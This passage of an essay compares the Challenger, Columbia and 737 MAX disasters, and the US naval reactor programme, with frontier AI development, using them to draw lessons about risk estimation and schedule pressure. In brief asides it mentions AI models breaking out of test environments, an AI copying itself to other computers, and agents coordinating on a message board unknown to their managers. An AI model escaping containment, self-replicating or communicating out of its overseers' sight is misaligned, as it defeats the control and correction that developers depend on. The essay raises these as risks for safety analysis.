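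NASA flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two crews, according to The Planetary Society's *Space Shuttle, the World's First Reusable Spacecraft*. That is one loss in about 68 flights, close to the engineers' estimate. If the managers' estimate had been right, the chance of losing two or more shuttles in 135 flights would have been about one in a million.

But even the engineers may have been too optimistic about the early flights. collectSPACE describes a later NASA study that put the risk at 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next sixteen, the last of which was Challenger's final flight. At those odds, NASA had only about a 7% chance of completing the 24 earlier flights without a disaster. Those successes may have been mostly luck, though they looked like proof of safety. Under the rule for clean tests, 24 flights without a loss could show only that the risk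 was probably below about 12% per flight.

### Vaughan's objection

NASA's managers had reasons to hurry to launch Challenger, because the agency had persuaded Congress to fund the shuttle by promising frequent, economical flights that would earn money from satellite companies. In the usual account, the managers also knew the launch was dangerous and risked the crew's lives to keep to the schedule.

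In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan said she began her research on Challenger looking for an organisation that broke its own rules, and NASA seemed to fit. After studying the original records, she concluded in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998) that the managers had followed NASA's rules, including those on what to report to their superiors. She called the launch a "mistake, not misconduct".

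Her explanation is the normalisation of deviance, the process by which the building firm's crew stopped seeing a missing guardrail as an exception. Each time the rings came back damaged, engineers and managers at first thought the risk had increased. They then analysed the damage, found what seemed to be a local cause, made a repair and concluded that the risk was acceptable. The next flight often had no damage. When they found worse damage, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted instead of with the original design, which allowed none.

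Vaughan thinks the schedule mattered indirectly, by making a long halt for tests seem unreasonable to engineers as well as managers. NASA's respect for numbers had a similar effect, because reviews gave little weight to an engineer's strong worry if the data behind it were weak. Senior officials could not easily correct the mistake, because the shuttle had 60 million parts and they depended on summaries from the people who had already decided that the joints were acceptable. Vaughan writes that on the night before the launch, all but one of Thiokol's engineers expected further damage but not a catastrophe.

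The Presidential Commission was harsher, concluding that Thiokol's managers had overruled their engineers at Marshall's urging "in order to accommodate a major customer". Vaughan's account explains the years before the launch better than it explains the last night, when managers reversed a clear recommendation from the people who knew the joint best. The two explanations are compatible, because a demand for conclusive numbers helped whoever wanted to keep to the schedule. They still call for different remedies, because the threat of punishment may deter a manager who knowingly gambles but does little to stop one who believes the risk is normal.

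NASA changed its management after Challenger and still repeated the pattern. Insulating foam had broken off the shuttle's fuel tank on many flights, and staff had come to treat this as a maintenance problem. In 2003 a piece of foam damaged Columbia's wing, and its crew of seven died during re-entry. A woman at a NASA lunch later told Vaughan in tears, "I can't believe we did this again," according to Columbia Magazine.

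### The 737 MAX and its timetable

Competition from Airbus set Boeing's schedule for the 737 MAX. In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its short-haul airliner with engines that burned about 15% less fuel. In July 2011 American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for years, ordered 260 Airbus jets. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft, but it quickly decided to put new engines on the 737 instead, which would take less time. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020) describes the MAX as the 12th derivative of the 737, which regulators had first certified in 1967.

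Keeping the old design also saved airlines money on training. Boeing promised that pilots who already flew the 737 would not need simulator training to fly the MAX, and agreed to give Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if they did. Any new feature that pilots had to learn about therefore threatened the schedule and the price.

The new engines were larger, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher on the wing. In some steep manoeuvres this tended to push the nose up. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to push it down again. The aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS relied on only one at a time. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly in normal flight.

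During development, Boeing greatly increased how far MCAS could move the tail. It still assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction and respond within seconds, although their manual did not mention the system. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the committee's final report, describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic.

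The FAA, the American aviation regulator, did not check all this itself. American law lets it delegate certification work to the manufacturer's employees, who act for the FAA but are paid by the manufacturer. This is sensible up to a point, because Boeing's engineers know their aircraft better than the FAA's staff do. But some of these employees knew things about MCAS that never reached the FAA. Boeing also persuaded the FAA to leave MCAS out of the manual when the officials responsible did not know how powerful it had become.

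Lion Air flight 610 crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both cases, a faulty reading from one sensor had triggered MCAS. The US House committee blamed production pressure, faulty assumptions, concealment by Boeing and weak oversight by the FAA, as JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) summarises. The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report, which concentrates on Boeing and the FAA. Indonesian investigators also found errors in maintenance and in the crew's response, but designers have to expect such errors because pilots and mechanics make them every day.

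### A projection of 15 crashes

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA had a chance to reconsider the risk it had accepted. On 7 November 2018 it issued an emergency directive that told pilots how to handle the malfunction. It then calculated the risk of leaving the design unchanged, and finished on 3 December, according to FlightGlobal. Marco Eagle's *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) reports that the FAA expected 15.4 fatal accidents over about 45 years in a fleet of 4,800 aircraft. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

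AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) gives the assumption that mattered most, which was that 99 crews in 100 would react correctly within ten seconds. If the other crews account for all the projected accidents, the FAA was expecting about 1,540 malfunctions over the life of the fleet:

1,540 malfunctions × 1% of crews failing = 15.4 fatal accidents

If one crew in ten had failed instead, the same calculation would have given 154 accidents, so the estimate of the aircraft's safety depended on a guess about how pilots would perform when frightened.

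This arithmetic also helps explain the decision to keep flying. Only about 350 of the planned 4,800 aircraft were in service that winter. If the risk was the same for every aircraft in every year, the chance of a crash over the next three months was only around 1%. Steve Dickson, who became head of the FAA in 2019, defended the decision at a hearing that December. According to Aerospace America, he said the FAA had believed its directive was sufficient.

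The Ethiopian aircraft crashed 97 days after the FAA finished its analysis. The FAA's estimate was probably badly wrong, though it may have been very unlucky. The FAA had assumed that crews would almost certainly respond correctly, just after a crew had failed to save an aircraft from the same fault. It could have checked how its estimate would change if that assumption was wrong, as the physicists did for the reaction that might have ignited the atmosphere.

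Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee, asked why the FAA had not grounded the MAX as soon as it saw the result. An expert panel of the National Academies of Sciences later recommended 13 improvements to the FAA's method. The FAA's refusal to discuss the 2018 analysis with the panel, reported in The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA’s faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*, made it harder to learn from the most important example.

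### How far the comparison with AI holds

The two accidents differ from a possible AI catastrophe in ways that affect what a developer can learn from them:

| | Space shuttle | 737 MAX | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rates | Roughly known from thousands of earlier rockets | Well known for airliners, guessed for this fault | Measurable for small failures, unknown for catastrophes |
| Harm | The crew | People on board | Potentially anyone |
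| Understanding of the design | Good, except for the joint | Good at Boeing, poor among pilots and at the FAA | Poor, even among developers |
| Outside power to stop it | None over NASA's decision to launch | The FAA and foreign regulators | The EU within its own market, but no American regulator |
| Stopping and repairing | 32 months | 20 months | Quick if the company runs the model, impossible once others have the weights |

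The 737 MAX's problem was obvious by March 2019 because modern airliners crash so rarely that two similar accidents to a new model within five months were very unlikely to be a coincidence. AI catastrophes have no known base rate for developers to use in this way. Developers have records of smaller failures, such as models breaking out of test environments, and can study them as Thiokol should have studied its damaged O-rings, but nobody knows how many such escapes correspond to one disaster.

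The harm from a plane crash also stops at the crash site, and grounding the other aircraft protects everyone who would have flown in them. An AI system that had copied itself to other computers, or had helped someone release a disease, could keep causing harm after its developer switched off the original. Boeing had months after the Lion Air crash to correct its mistake, but an AI developer may therefore not have that time.

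Engineers could fix the shuttle and the 737 MAX because they could find out exactly what had gone wrong. They redesigned the shuttle's joint, and Boeing changed MCAS so that it compares both sensors and cannot keep overriding the pilots. AI developers can retrain a model that misbehaves, but they usually cannot pinpoint the cause or show that they have removed it. Feynman argued that surviving a danger once does not guarantee surviving it again unless engineers completely understand it, a standard no frontier developer can meet today.

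The 737 MAX also suggests that giving a regulator the power to stop AI would not be enough. The FAA could have grounded the aircraft in the months between the two crashes but did not. After the second crash, China grounded it first, European regulators followed, and the FAA grounded it on 13 March, three days after the accident. Having several regulators who could act separately probably saved lives. The European Commission could similarly restrict an AI model that American officials were willing to leave on sale.

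An AI model is easier to stop using than an aircraft or a shuttle, as long as the developer alone holds the weights. The developer can withdraw the model within minutes, whereas airlines had to park hundreds of 737 MAX aircraft, and a shuttle crew could not turn back once the boosters were burning. Developers can also run thousands of tests without putting a crew at risk, provided that they contain the model properly.

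The comparison is stronger on the human side, which does not depend on the technology. The OpenAI managers who restarted their tests without knowing about the agents' message board were in much the same position as Aldrich, whose subordinates had discussed the O-rings for hours and never told him. NASA came to trust its joints because they kept holding, much as METR became more confident about Claude Opus 4.6 after weeks of public use without a major incident.

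### The races that nobody remembers

Conclusions drawn from famous disasters are unreliable unless they are also checked against successful projects. Suppose investigators found schedule pressure in nine accidents out of ten. If nine successful projects out of ten had been under the same pressure, the finding would not be evidence that pressure caused the accidents. Challenger's managers made the same mistake when they looked only at flights with damaged O-rings and left out the flights without damage.

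Airbus, which was in the same race as Boeing, provides one such comparison. It delivered the A320neo first, in January 2016, and no design fault in that aircraft has caused a similar series of crashes. Airbus had an easier task, because the A320 stood higher off the ground and so had more room for large engines. Competition therefore cannot explain the 737 MAX crashes by itself. Boeing was also behind, had an older design and had promised airlines that their pilots would need no simulator training.

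The race to develop a COVID-19 vaccine is a more hopeful example. Companies and governments saved time by risking money on factories before they knew whether the vaccines worked, rather than by skipping the large trials. In September 2020, nine competing companies publicly promised not to seek approval until they had results from those trials. American regulators also required about two months of follow-up for at least half the volunteers. The race did not lead to a disaster like Challenger, although some rare side effects appeared only after millions of people had been vaccinated.

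The US naval reactor programme ran longer and under greater military pressure. Admiral Hyman Rickover began it in the late 1940s, and the first nuclear submarine, USS Nautilus, went to sea in January 1955. The navy has since accumulated more than 7,000 reactor-years of operation without a reactor accident that harmed a crew or released a dangerous amount of radioactivity. The Soviet navy was in the same race, and its record was much worse. In 1961 the submarine K-19 lost its reactor coolant, and eight of the men who repaired it died of radiation within weeks. In 1985 a reactor exploded during refuelling near Vladivostok and killed ten people.

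Rickover accepted less risk partly by choosing his technology conservatively. He built a complete reactor on land in Idaho and ran it before Nautilus sailed. He interviewed officers for the programme himself, insisted on strict training, and joined the first sea trials of new submarines. Staff and contractors reported problems directly to his office, which made it harder for middle managers to hold back problems they thought unimportant. He also stayed for over three decades, so he could not leave the consequences of a shortcut to a successor. The board that investigated the Columbia accident cited the programme as a model for NASA.

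His office was responsible for both building the reactors and keeping them safe, so the programme does not fit the usual advice to separate the two. It worked at least partly because he cared more about safety than most builders do, and a company cannot count on finding someone like that. Safe reactors also did not guarantee safe submarines. USS Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people on board, probably after a pipe failed and the reactor shut down. The cautious procedure for restarting the reactor may have deprived the crew of the power they needed to reach the surface. The navy responded with a strict inspection programme for the rest of the submarine, and it has not lost a submarine that passed those inspections.

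AI developers could copy much of this, including full trials in a contained setting, direct reporting of bad news and leaders who stay responsible for their decisions. Rickover's other advantages would be harder to copy. His engineers understood the physics of their reactors well enough to calculate large margins of safety, and they did not have to replace the design every few months. He could also make the navy wait, because no American competitor was offering to deliver a less carefully built reactor sooner.
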